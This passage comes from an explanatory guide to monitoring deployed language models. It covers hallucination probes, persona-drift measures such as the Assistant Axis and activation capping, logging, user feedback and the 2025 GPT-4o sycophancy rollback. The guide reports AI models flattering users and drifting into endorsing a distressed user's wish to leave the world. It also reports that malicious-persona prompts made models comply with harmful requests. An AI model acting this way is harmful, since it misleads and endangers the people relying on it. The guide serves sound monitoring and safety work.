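With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, the linear probe caught 65% of the false entities in Llama-3.3-70B's long factual replies, and the LoRA probe caught 72%. At that threshold, a reply with 20 entities, all correct, has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. An operator could highlight doubtful words at this rate, but could not send every flagged reply to a person for review.

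Obeso and colleagues also tested a system that replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as the probe scored any token above 0.5. On a set of hard factual questions, this raised the share of attempted questions that Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly from 27.9% to 50.4%, but cut the share of questions it attempted from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 and correct answers from about 21 to 10. The researchers judged the trade-off impractical for real products, but a medicines helpline might accept it if a pharmacist could take the questions the system declined.

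Another drawback of the LoRA version is that it changes the model that writes the replies. A judge model rated replies from the modified Llama-3.1-8B better than the original's in only 35.9% of cases. Adding a training penalty for departing from the original model's output raised that to 52.8% and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890. A plain linear probe avoids this problem because it reads the model's internal activity without changing it.

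Some errors contain no false entity. "The shop's Leeds branch accepts online returns" may be false even though both the branch and the returns service exist. The labelling process sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but the method does not reliably cover false relationships between real things. The researchers also did not train it to detect when a reply contradicts a document in the prompt.

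### How a benchmark can give away the answer

A probe can score well on a benchmark without detecting hallucination. Suppose a test set pairs each correct answer with a false one that ChatGPT wrote on request, and the false answers tend to be longer. Activations carry information about the input's length and style as well as its content, so a probe can learn to recognise the longer answers. It would then fail on the support chat, where one model writes the true and false replies in the same style.

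PARALLAX, the comparison by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, tried to measure this effect. Its control, the program that compares only the wording of the two answers, was almost perfect on the general questions in HaluEval. The control scored 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, the other three collections with both answers in the prompt. PARALLAX treated any detector that scored within 0.05 of the control as suspect.

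One direct test supports their explanation. Their probe DRIFT, which reads how activations change between layers, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers. Its AUROC fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions.

The comparison covered 22 detection methods and 12 downloadable models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, but only Llama-3.3-70B was tested with all 22 methods. The other eleven models were each tested with four methods on two collections.

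Two probes trained on labelled examples did well on HaluBench, a collection whose prompts do not contain both answers. DRIFT scored 0.915, and SAPLMA, a single-layer linear probe published in 2023, scored 0.911. Both averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. But the text control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so differences in wording may account for part of the probes' success.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report near-chance scores on RAGTruth, from 0.43 to 0.57, for all 22 methods, but their results table has two exceptions. A method that measures how activations vary across ten answers scored 0.78, and another probe scored 0.39. DRIFT's score on the medical collection is also inconsistent, at 0.55 in this table and 0.89 in a later one.

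The RAGTruth test was also small. The researchers held back a fifth of 500 replies, about 100, with roughly 31 in one class and 69 in the other. At that size, a detector that guesses at random would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests. Scores between 0.43 and 0.57 are therefore consistent with guessing, or with a signal too weak to detect in 100 replies. The 0.78 is well outside the range for guessing, and the test is worth repeating on more data.

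### Whether the objection reaches the entity study

The main objection does not apply to the work of Obeso and colleagues. They used none of the six collections in PARALLAX, and no prompt contained a correct answer beside a false one. Their models wrote freely, and the text was labelled afterwards using web searches. Hussain and Kantarcioglu cite the study but did not test its probes.

A milder form of the objection remains open, because Obeso and colleagues did not include a control that reads only the text. Page numbers in citations, for example, are probably wrong more often than the names of capital cities. A probe could learn such patterns from the words alone, without using any information about what the model knows.

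One of their results fits this possibility. Probes trained on one model also worked on text by the other four, typically losing only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. A probe applied to another model's text has no access to the activations that produced it, so it must rely on the text and on information stored in its own model. Another result counts against the simplest version of this possibility, that the probes merely flag the types of entity that are most often wrong. They did about equally well within each type, such as dates, people and organisations.

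The probes may also have learned to flag obscure entities, because an entity was labelled as hallucinated if the web search found too little information, even if the entity was correct. The shop could therefore get a false alarm on a correct parcel number.

Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier trained on the same labelled replies would show how much the activations add. A probe that relied on wording could still be useful if the same wording accompanied errors in the operator's own feature, but it might fail if the subject or style changed.

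In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained linear probes on two of three question sets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exams) and tested them on the third. On Gemma 3 12B, the probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.57. Adding a few trained inputs to the prompt helped on familiar question sets, but AUROC on unfamiliar ones was still only 0.52 to 0.63. Obeso and colleagues' probes carried over better, possibly because their training data was broader, but no experiment has isolated the reason.

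RAGTruth is the closer comparison for a support chat that answers from help pages, because it covers answers that depart from a supplied document, while the entity study covers facts about the world. Both sets of results can be right, but the shop has little evidence so far that a probe would catch its chat misreading the returns policy.

### Matching the detector to the cause of an error

No kind of detector does best everywhere, and one reason may be that hallucinations have different causes. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, distinguish four. The examples here come from the imaginary shop:

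| Cause | Example | Detectors that should suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model has no information on whether a shoe is waterproof and guesses | Resampling; activation probes |
| Wrong knowledge | The model learned an old sixty-day rule and repeats it confidently | Comparison with a source |
| Distraction | The model knows the rule for sale items, but the word "Christmas" in the question brings up the holiday rule | Removing words from the question |
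| Unstable reasoning | The model adds up a refund and gets a different total each time | Resampling; activation probes |

Tong and colleagues propose a method that removes words. In one of their examples, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but did not play with the All-Stars. The answer must be Stewart, because Clapton played with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. The researchers suggest that the model associates "Warner Bros." more strongly with Clapton, and that this association outweighed the clue about the All-Stars.

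The detector first measures how much each keyword affects the model's preference between the two answers. It then removes the most influential keyword and repeats the measurement. If that keyword had drawn the model to the wrong answer, the preference tends to shift to the other answer. If the original answer was right, removing the keyword usually leaves no clear preference. A classifier trained on labelled examples converts these changes into a score.

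Tong and colleagues compared this method with others on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. These are the best AUROC values in each family:

| Detector family | Scientists (facts the model knew) | Trivia | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Removing words | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Activation probes | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Resampling | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
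| Comparison with a source | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

For the questions about scientists, only the source-based detector had each person's full profile. Tong and colleagues also estimated how much each cause contributed to the errors, attributing 57% to distraction on both the scientist questions and the reading questions. Removing words worked very well on both, as their theory predicts.

The other two columns, mathematics and trivia, fit less well. Distraction was also the most common cause of errors in mathematics, at 47%, but activation probes and resampling did better there than removing words. The researchers suggest that in calculations the distraction spreads over many steps, so removing one phrase has little effect. On trivia, wrong knowledge caused 48% of errors and distraction only 11%, so comparison with sources should have done best, but removing words scored 0.13 higher.

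This may be partly because the word-removal detector and the probes were trained on labelled examples, while the resampling methods were not. Tong and colleagues also used repeated answers to assign causes, which overlaps with what resampling detectors measure. They warn that these cause labels are not meant for choosing a detector for an individual reply.

The scheme is more useful once an operator has collected some confirmed errors. If the shop finds that most of them repeat an outdated rule, it should improve its source checks before it adds resampling or trains a probe. If the causes are mixed, combining detectors can help. On mathematics, adding either activation probes or resampling to the word-removal method raised its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.82.

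### Who can use a probe

Reading activations requires access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and control of the software that runs it. Companies that develop their own models have both, as do operators that run downloadable ones such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma. A customer of a closed API, a service that accepts and returns text, cannot train or run a probe on the model behind it. The provider would have to run the probe and pass on the scores. The word-removal method has the same limitation in its published form, because it alters the model's internal representation of a word and reads the probabilities of both answers.

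A customer of a closed service can instead run each finished reply through a downloadable model and probe that model's activations, though this takes extra computation. The cross-model results of Obeso and colleagues support the idea, and Mrykhin and Malykh found that the largest of their models was usually the best detector, even for text written by other models.

Probes may also work least well on text from the largest models, where customers need them most. Obeso and colleagues found that every probe did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a smaller model lacks the knowledge to recognise what a larger one got right. The largest model in either study had 70 billion parameters, and neither study tested replies from the leading commercial models of 2026.

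An operator with access to the model's weights can start training a probe with a modest amount of data. Linear probes trained on 2,000 labelled replies per model reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on long factual text for Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. The probe will probably need retraining after each model update, because its weight vector w is fitted to one model's activations, and a new version may encode the same information differently.

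## Detecting persona drift

A detector can often identify a hallucination from one reply, but to detect persona drift, the operator has to compare later replies in a conversation with earlier ones, and both with a description of the intended character. A reply such as "I'm always here for you, my dear" may contain no false claim, and a companionship app might want that tone.

### Measuring character from the text

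The operator first has to write the intended character down, because a model's default character is vague. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument that training leaves "the assistant" as an underspecified fictional character, and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. A system prompt that asks only for a friendly and helpful tone leaves those gaps open. A specification for the shop's chat should describe behaviour that a reader could check in a single reply:

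- It writes at most four sentences unless the customer asks for more.
- It keeps to orders, deliveries, returns and products.
- It tells any customer who asks that it is an automated assistant.
- It claims no feelings, memories or friendship.
- If a customer seems distressed, it suggests talking to someone they trust or to a helpline.

A judge model can score replies against this list, say from 0 for wholly out of character to 3 for fully in character. The operator should hide each reply's position in the conversation from the judge, because it could bias the judge towards scoring late replies lower. Suppose the operator scores 200 conversations of more than thirty turns, and the replies average 2.8 in the first five turns and 2.1 after turn thirty. This fall suggests drift. Both averages must come from the same conversations, because customers who stay for thirty turns probably write differently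 from those who leave after two. If an update lowers both averages equally, the cause is a persona shift.

These scores also depend on what the customer wrote, since a warm message tends to get a warm answer. Asking the same questions at intervals removes that variation. The operator's software copies the conversation so far, adds a question such as "Are we friends?", records the answer and deletes the copy. The customer never sees the question, and it cannot affect the rest of the conversation.

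*SPASM* (2026), a system for generating simulated conversations, scores such answers without a judge. It turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compares it with the answer to the same question before the conversation began:

drift at turn t = 1 − cosine similarity(answer at turn t, first answer)

The result is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. It increases with harmless changes of meaning as well as harmful ones, so a person still has to read the answers that changed.

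Counting marker words takes almost no compute and can cover every reply. The shop might count "my dear", "I feel" and "I'll always", and compare their rates early and late in conversations. But someone has to choose the words in advance. Some OpenAI models acquired an odd habit of mentioning goblins, which a count of "goblin" would have caught, but few operators would have thought to include that word.

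### Two chatbots in conversation

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of persona drift using repeated questions. They gave two copies of the same model their own system prompts, such as an instruction always to reply in French, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds, with one copy playing the user.

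The researchers went back to each round and replaced the user's message with a test question. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating how likely the text was to be French. They wrote 100 system prompts, each with its own scoring program, covering the model's character, its language, the format of its answers, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember. Using programs avoided the errors of a judge model, but it works only for rules that a program can check.

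In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the model followed its own system prompt less and less. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. A customer who writes to a shop's chatbot in an intimate style might likewise make its replies more intimate.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model's instructions were losing their influence on its output. A language model uses attention weights to decide how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In one part of a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within a turn and dropped sharply between turns. Li and colleagues note that this shows only a correlation between the drop in attention and the drift. Both models they tested for drift, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are several generations old.

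### Character after hours of coding

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, applied the repeated-question method to newer models and real work. Volunteers donated 57 long sessions with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. The researchers copied a session at several points and asked each copy questions unrelated to the task. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they resembled a standard assistant's, and the drift gap was the difference:

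drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it has no preferences. After hours of coding, it might name Python as its favourite language and explain why. The size of the change depended heavily on the question. These averages cover six models from different companies that drifted:

| Subject | Example question | Drift gap |
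|---|---|---:|
| Identity | Who are you? | 0.09 |
| Experience | What did you do yesterday? | 0.40 |
| Preference | What's your favorite book? | 0.42 |
| Coding | Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs? | 0.61 |
| Relationship | What do you think of me? | 0.63 |

Asking "Who are you?" detected almost no drift. A model can keep giving its correct name long after its manner has changed, so the shop would learn more by asking about friendship or feelings.

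On the five coding questions, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30 in the session the researchers used to compare models. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, which the researchers call an unexplained exception. This may be because it averaged only 0.88 out of 3 after filler, so it had little room to fall. An operator that tracks only the change could pass a model that was out of character from the start.

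Whether a test finds drift can depend on the choice of judge. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, their main judge gave an average gap of 0.17. Across five judges, the average ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so some judges' scores showed a slight improvement. The judges agreed more closely on which models drifted most. An operator can use a judge to compare two versions of a feature if it uses the same judge throughout, but it should put little weight on the size of a small gap.

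The gap was also present at the first checkpoint of the sessions and shrank slightly afterwards, rather than building up slowly. In one session sampled more closely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, while Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 0.04 after five steps and 0.68 after twenty-five. Compaction, in which the coding tool replaces a long history with a summary, made no consistent difference.

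Sessions with shuffled contents, and sessions from an unrelated task, had much the same effect as the original session. The models therefore seem more likely to have been adapting to the style of the surrounding text than gradually forgetting their instructions. In the comparison of 23 models, that text came from a session with Claude, so most of the models were continuing another model's work. Whatever the cause, limiting conversation length would not have prevented drift that appeared within the first few steps.

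Whether such drift matters depends on the feature's specification. A programmer may not mind if a coding assistant has a favourite language, but the same sessions also affected how some models followed instructions. When told to output one command and nothing else, four Claude models typically wrote replies 1.5 to 10 times as long after a real session as after filler. Newer models mostly kept to strict formats.

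A short reminder restored the scores. Sonnet 5 averaged 1.54 without one and 2.91 after a message that described it as an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user and gave an example of a brief answer. Reminders in the same format about unrelated subjects raised the score only to between 1.90 and 2.16. However, the successful reminder practically dictated the answers to the test questions, so the result shows only that the model followed a recent instruction. An operator who tries the same remedy should measure its effect on ordinary replies.

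### How the Assistant Axis works

An operator with access to a model's activations can track its character without asking it questions or paying for a judge. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a way to do this for three downloadable models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The idea is to find the direction in which activations move when a model stops being its usual self and plays somebody else. The researchers did this in four steps:

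1. They listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and jester, and wrote five system prompts for each. The model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role.
2. They collected another 1,200 replies to the same questions from the model as its ordinary self, with no system prompt or with a plain one such as "Respond as yourself".
3. A judge model checked how fully each reply took on its role. The researchers dropped roles that the model would not play often enough.
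4. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in the remaining replies, which gave one list of numbers for each role and one for the default assistant.

The axis is the difference between the default and the average role:

v = mean default activation − mean of the role activations

For this formula, the researchers used only replies in which the model played its role fully. A separate analysis supports the result. They looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without labelling which roles were like an assistant. In all three models that direction largely matched v, with reviewers and consultants at one end and characters such as ghosts and bards at the other.

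Changing the activations also changed the behaviour. When told to act as an economist, Qwen named the company that made it, but it claimed to have been born in São Paulo once the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end.

To score a reply, the operator averages its activations to get h, then projects h onto the axis v. If v has a length of 1, the projection is h·v. Suppose a layer has three activations and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). An early reply from the shop's chat has h = (2, 3, 1), which gives 1.2 + 2.4 + 0 = 3.6. A much later reply has h = (1, 0.5, 4) and scores 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.0, so the model has moved away from its default character. The third activation rose from 1 to 4, but this doesn't affect the score because the third component of v is 0. Scores aren't comparable across models or layers, so each operator has to learn what is normal for its own.

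### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then scored 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 played the user, and the models under test had no system prompt.

All three models stayed close to their default character in coding conversations. They mostly did so in writing conversations too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, perhaps because some users asked for a particular literary voice. All three moved well away from the assistant end in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the model's own nature. Llama drifted most in conversations about its own nature.

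A statistical model using only the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the score had moved since the previous reply. Scores tended to be low after emotional disclosures and demands that the language model describe its inner experience, and high after practical questions, technical explanations and requests for edits.

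A model can return to its usual character without intervention. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its score dropped immediately. After several requests for ordinary explanations, the score returned to the normal range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. An operator that measured only the last reply of each conversation would miss such temporary drift.

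These findings seem to conflict with ContextEcho, where coding sessions did change the models' character. But Lu and colleagues scored replies about code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted far longer coding sessions to ask personal questions. A coding assistant could therefore look stable while discussing code and show drift only when the user changes the subject.

### How well the score predicts harm

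A low score is a problem only if it goes with bad replies. To test whether it does, Lu and colleagues combined 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns. They followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time, and counted how often the model complied.

Lower scores on the opening reply went with higher rates of harmful answers, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.52. The score therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Far from that end, the role made a large difference. "Angel" and "demon" scored about the same, but the demon complied more often.

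A high score is therefore fairly reassuring about this kind of harm, while a low one is a reason to read the conversation. The reported result is a correlation, without the recall or false positive rate an operator would need before using the score to trigger alarms. The test also put the model into a role at the start, so it did not measure how often a model becomes harmful after gradually drifting into a role.

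The evidence for gradual drift comes from individual conversations. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's first replies were cautious and described its purpose as giving assistance. Later replies claimed a special relationship with the user, and the model's score slowly fell. Towards the end, the user wrote about wanting to leave the world behind. Llama's reply endorsed the idea and did not treat it as a mental health emergency.

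The score had been falling before that reply, so an alarm might have come in time for a person to step in. But the researchers chose this conversation to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how many harmless conversations would have set off the same alarm.

### Limiting drift with activation capping

The axis can also be used to change the model's behaviour. Activation capping sets a minimum score, τ, and corrects the activations whenever they fall below it:

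h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ = 2 in the earlier example, the early reply's score of 3.6 makes h·v − τ equal to 1.6. The smaller of 1.6 and 0 is 0, so the activations don't change. The later reply's score of 1.0 makes the difference −1, so the formula adds one whole v to the activations. This turns (1, 0.5, 4) into (1.6, 1.3, 4), whose score is exactly 2. The correction changes the activations only along the axis. The real system applies it at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

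The paper reports that capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% with no loss of capability, while Anthropic's summary of the research puts the reduction at roughly 50%. The paper is the better source because it describes the tests. Lu and colleagues measured harmful replies with 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a malicious persona and then asked for something harmful. They measured capability with four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some capping settings slightly improved the benchmark scores.

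Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Even starting from 65%, a 60% cut would leave harmful replies to about one prompt in four. The researchers chose the layers and threshold that did best in these same tests, so the result on new prompts could be somewhat worse.

These were deliberate attacks, and there is much less evidence that capping stops gradual drift. Lu and colleagues replayed a few conversations with capping switched on. Llama then treated the distressed user's messages as a warning sign and suggested contact with other people. In another conversation, where Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions about awakening an AI, the capped model was more cautious. The user's messages stayed the same in each replay, so the replays cannot show how a person would have reacted to the better replies. The researchers do not claim that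 those replies were the best way to help someone at risk.

An operator that wants to try capping must choose τ. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of scores in their collection of default and role-played replies, and add that the average default reply scored near that point. This is puzzling, because default replies should score above most role-play. Setting τ from the feature's own approved replies would be safer. The software that runs the model may also affect capability. In a related experiment, benchmark scores were consistently 2–3% lower with vLLM than with the slower program the researchers had used before. The operator should therefore repeat the capability tests on its own servers.

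### Following one trait at a time

Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers and others introduced in 2025, measure individual traits. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain description of a trait, such as "flatters the user", and collects activations from two contrasting groups of replies. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

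trait vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

The arithmetic and scoring are the same as for the Assistant Axis. A reply whose activations project strongly onto the flattery vector is probably flattering. An operator can also suppress the trait by subtracting some of the vector while the model writes.

The Assistant Axis can register a change in the shop's chat that nobody predicted, but a low score does not show whether the chat has become romantic, mystical or just playful. A flattery vector identifies one specific trait and misses most others. It may detect a model that flatters customers but otherwise behaves like an ordinary assistant, as GPT-4o did after an update in 2025. The score on the Assistant Axis would not necessarily fall in that case.

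The operator can also use persona vectors to check an update before release, by putting the same questions to the old and new versions and comparing their average scores for each trait. According to Lu and colleagues, the original work showed that the vectors could detect changes in behaviour caused by further training. Once the operator has computed the vectors, each extra trait adds only one more multiplication and sum per reply, so the operator can track every trait that its specification forbids.

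### Adapting the measures to a real feature

The Assistant Axis measures how close the model is to its default character, which may not be the character the operator wants. If a toy shop tells its chatbot to talk like a pirate, the score will be low from the first message, and a rise could mean that the chatbot has stopped playing the pirate. The operator should record the scores of approved pirate conversations and look for departures from them in either direction.

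An operator could also build its own axis by subtracting the average activations of out-of-character replies from those of approved ones. This follows the published method, but Lu and colleagues did not test it on an operator-written character. The operator would need labelled conversations to build the axis, and would need to test the axis on new ones before relying on it.

Another reason to run a trial is that the users were simulated. Lu and colleagues had people check that the conversations looked natural, but they instructed the simulated users to skip politeness, keep almost every message to two sentences and mainly give orders. Real customers ramble, apologise and come back the next day. The findings about which topics cause drift will probably apply to them better than the findings about the turn at which it begins.

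As with probes, customers of a closed API can use the axis only if their provider computes the score. The three models in the study have at most 70 billion parameters, and none was among the leading models when the paper appeared. The study ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off, and the other two models had no reasoning training. An operator of a newer downloadable model would have to compute a new axis and repeat the tests.

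Even with full access, the operator still needs to read some replies. Ding and colleagues took Qwen 3 32B after a coding session and pushed its activations back along the published axis. The projection recovered, but the judge's score for the text fell by 0.24. They applied the correction at a single layer, did not test capping, and used a judge that scored stated preferences, not harm. Their result still means that a normal score on the axis cannot confirm that the replies are in character. If the shop uses the axis to monitor every conversation, it should also have a judge or a member of staff grade a random sample of those that score as normal.

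## User feedback, logs and staged releases

The detectors described so far score replies and conversations. To act on a score, the operator also needs a log that records, for each request, which model, instructions and documents produced the reply. Customers' reactions can reveal failures that nobody built a detector for, and releasing updates in stages limits how many customers a new failure reaches.

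### What to log for each request

If a customer complains on Thursday that the shop's chatbot promised her sixty days, the cause might be an outdated help page, Tuesday's edit to the system prompt or a new version of the model. The staff can find out only if the software recorded the help page text, system prompt and model version used for that reply.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, publishes a list of fields for such records. One customer message can produce several records, for the search, the call to the model and each tool. A useful set for this reply might look like this, with invented values:

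| What to record | Example | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and response IDs | conv_481, resp_9 | Links a complaint to the exact reply |
| Model requested, model that answered | chat-large, chat-large-0914 | An update by the provider under the same name |
| System prompt version | prompt-37 | A bad edit to the instructions |
| Settings | top-p 0.99, 500 tokens at most | Nonsense or cut-off replies |
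| Documents retrieved | returns-2025, relevance 0.91 | An outdated or irrelevant page |
| Tool calls and results | order lookup, timed out | An answer about an order that no software looked up |
| Server group | Europe, group B | A routing or hardware fault |
| Detector result | claim check, 0.12, "unsupported" | A rise in unsupported claims |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers most of these. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that generated the response, because a request for "gpt-4" may go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". If the provider points the general name to a newer version, only the second field changes.

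OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has dedicated fields for a detector's results, covering the name of the check, its score, a label and an explanation. The label matters because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" from one detector and "not relevant" from another. The shop should also log the version of any judge model, since an update to the judge can change the scores even when the replies stay the same.

The operator has to add some fields itself, because the list includes a name for the prompt but no version number, and a server address but no server group. To identify the prompt version, the software can store a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. The server group is harder to record for customers of a closed API, who usually see only the provider's public address. During the routing error of August 2025, for example, they could not have logged which of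 Anthropic's servers handled a request.

These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August. A renamed field can make a chart drop to zero without an error message, so an operator should record which version of the conventions its software uses.

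### Keeping private text out of the log

A customer's messages may include her address, card number or health information. By default, software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions does not record the system prompt, messages or replies. OpenTelemetry also warns that tool inputs, tool results and search queries may be sensitive, and makes recording them optional.

An operator that needs the conversation text can put it in the log, which suits test systems and storage that already meets the privacy rules. For live features with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference in the log. An engineer can then study error rates by model version without access to users' conversations.

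Deleting names may not make a log anonymous. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's actions could help outsiders identify its user. The report also notes that the law may forbid sharing personal data in logs without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Privacy limits can also slow an investigation, as Anthropic's limits on reading conversations did in 2025.

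The shop could run its detectors as soon as the model replies, save the scores and delete the text. It could still count failures, but not check old replies with a better detector or show a reviewer why a reply scored badly. Keeping a small random sample of replies for a short time would help with both.

### What customers' reactions reveal

Many features put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply, but most customers ignore them. One participant in a NIST workshop said that people tend to ignore automated surveys or answer only when they are unhappy. Rao and colleagues add that some users do not know they can report a problem.

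Customers also cannot report errors they do not notice. Suppose a shop's chat sends 10,000 customers one reply each in a week, and 500 of the replies are wrong. A fifth of the customers with wrong replies notice the mistake, and a tenth of those press thumbs-down, giving 10 ratings. Another 380 customers dislike a correct reply, perhaps because the shop will not take their shoes back, and a tenth of them also press thumbs-down, giving 38 more. As a detector of errors, the button has a precision of 21% (10 of 48 ratings) and a recall of 2% (10 of 500 wrong replies). These numbers are invented, but operators can do the same calculation with their own.

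A thumbs-up can be misleading. A customer wrongly told that her deadline is sixty days away is happier than one correctly told that it is thirty. Ratings therefore tend to favour sycophantic replies, which flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Users who complain in writing can explain what went wrong, but they report matters of taste as well as faults. The data-labelling company Surge AI describes how some users protested that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic after it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025. OpenAI had found in its own tests that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic. An operator that judged the two models by the number of complaints might have preferred GPT-4o, the more flattering one.

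Praise from users can be a warning sign. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a *New York Times* article republished by The Star, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails were among the first signs of a serious problem, but a count of complaints would not have included them.

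Support tickets show the harm a mistake caused, but they come late. The customer with the sixty-day promise may write only when the warehouse refuses her parcel, weeks after the chat, and staff may file her ticket under "returns" without mentioning the chat. Staff could connect the ticket to the log by asking where she got the information and attaching the conversation ID. Customers who keep the unwanted shoes and don't complain never appear in the tickets.

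Behavioural signals cover customers who never leave ratings or comments. The software can count how often customers repeat a question, ask for a human or leave before the chat solves their problem. Each signal has more than one explanation. A customer may repeat a question because the first answer was wrong or because she did not like it, and a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask again. Frequent return visits may mean that people like the product, have come to depend on it or still have not had their problem solved.

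A signal also tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this problem, known as Goodhart's law. Thumbs-up ratings, for example, may correlate with good replies until a company trains its model to earn more of them. Feedback still helps teams find conversations to read and spot sudden changes after an update, but they have to estimate the failure rate from a random sample labelled by people.

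### Releasing an update in stages

Operators can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to a few people first. A typical sequence has four stages:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use by staff | Obvious faults, an odd tone, problems that nobody wrote a test for | Questions that only real customers ask |
| A small share of traffic | Crashes, slow replies, faults triggered by real requests | Rare failures, and faults on servers outside the trial |
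| A/B test | Differences between versions in anything the operator measures | Harm that nobody measures or that takes longer than the test |
| Full release | Rare failures and the effects of heavy load | The cause of a change, if no customers remain on the old version |

A small trial can miss rare failures. If the shop has 20,000 conversations a week and sends 1% of them to the new version, the trial covers 200. A failure that occurs once in 200 conversations has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. For a failure that occurs once in 2,000, the chance is below 10%, although at full release it would affect about ten customers a week. The trial should also include every server group, because some faults, such as Anthropic's mismatch in numerical precision, occur only on certain hardware.

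In an A/B test, the software assigns customers at random to the old or new version and compares the two groups over the same period, so a sale or a holiday affects both groups alike. It should assign versions by customer, not by message, so that nobody switches versions in the middle of a conversation. Even in a well-run test, a higher average rating can hide dangerous replies to a few distressed customers if most customers like the new version slightly more.

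Full release provides the most data but removes the comparison with the old version, unless the operator keeps a small random group on it for a few weeks. Operators that rent a model need to watch for the provider's updates, which can reach all the operators' customers at once. If the provider offers dated versions of the model, operators can request one and put the change through their own release stages.

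### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had passed its tests, but had to withdraw it within days. The main source is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. In a post with the same title, the programmer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's post to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

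OpenAI updates its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It combined this signal with other changes, some meant to make better use of fresher data and of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations.

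Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user ratings probably added to the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates these effects, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

Before release, the update went through several kinds of review:

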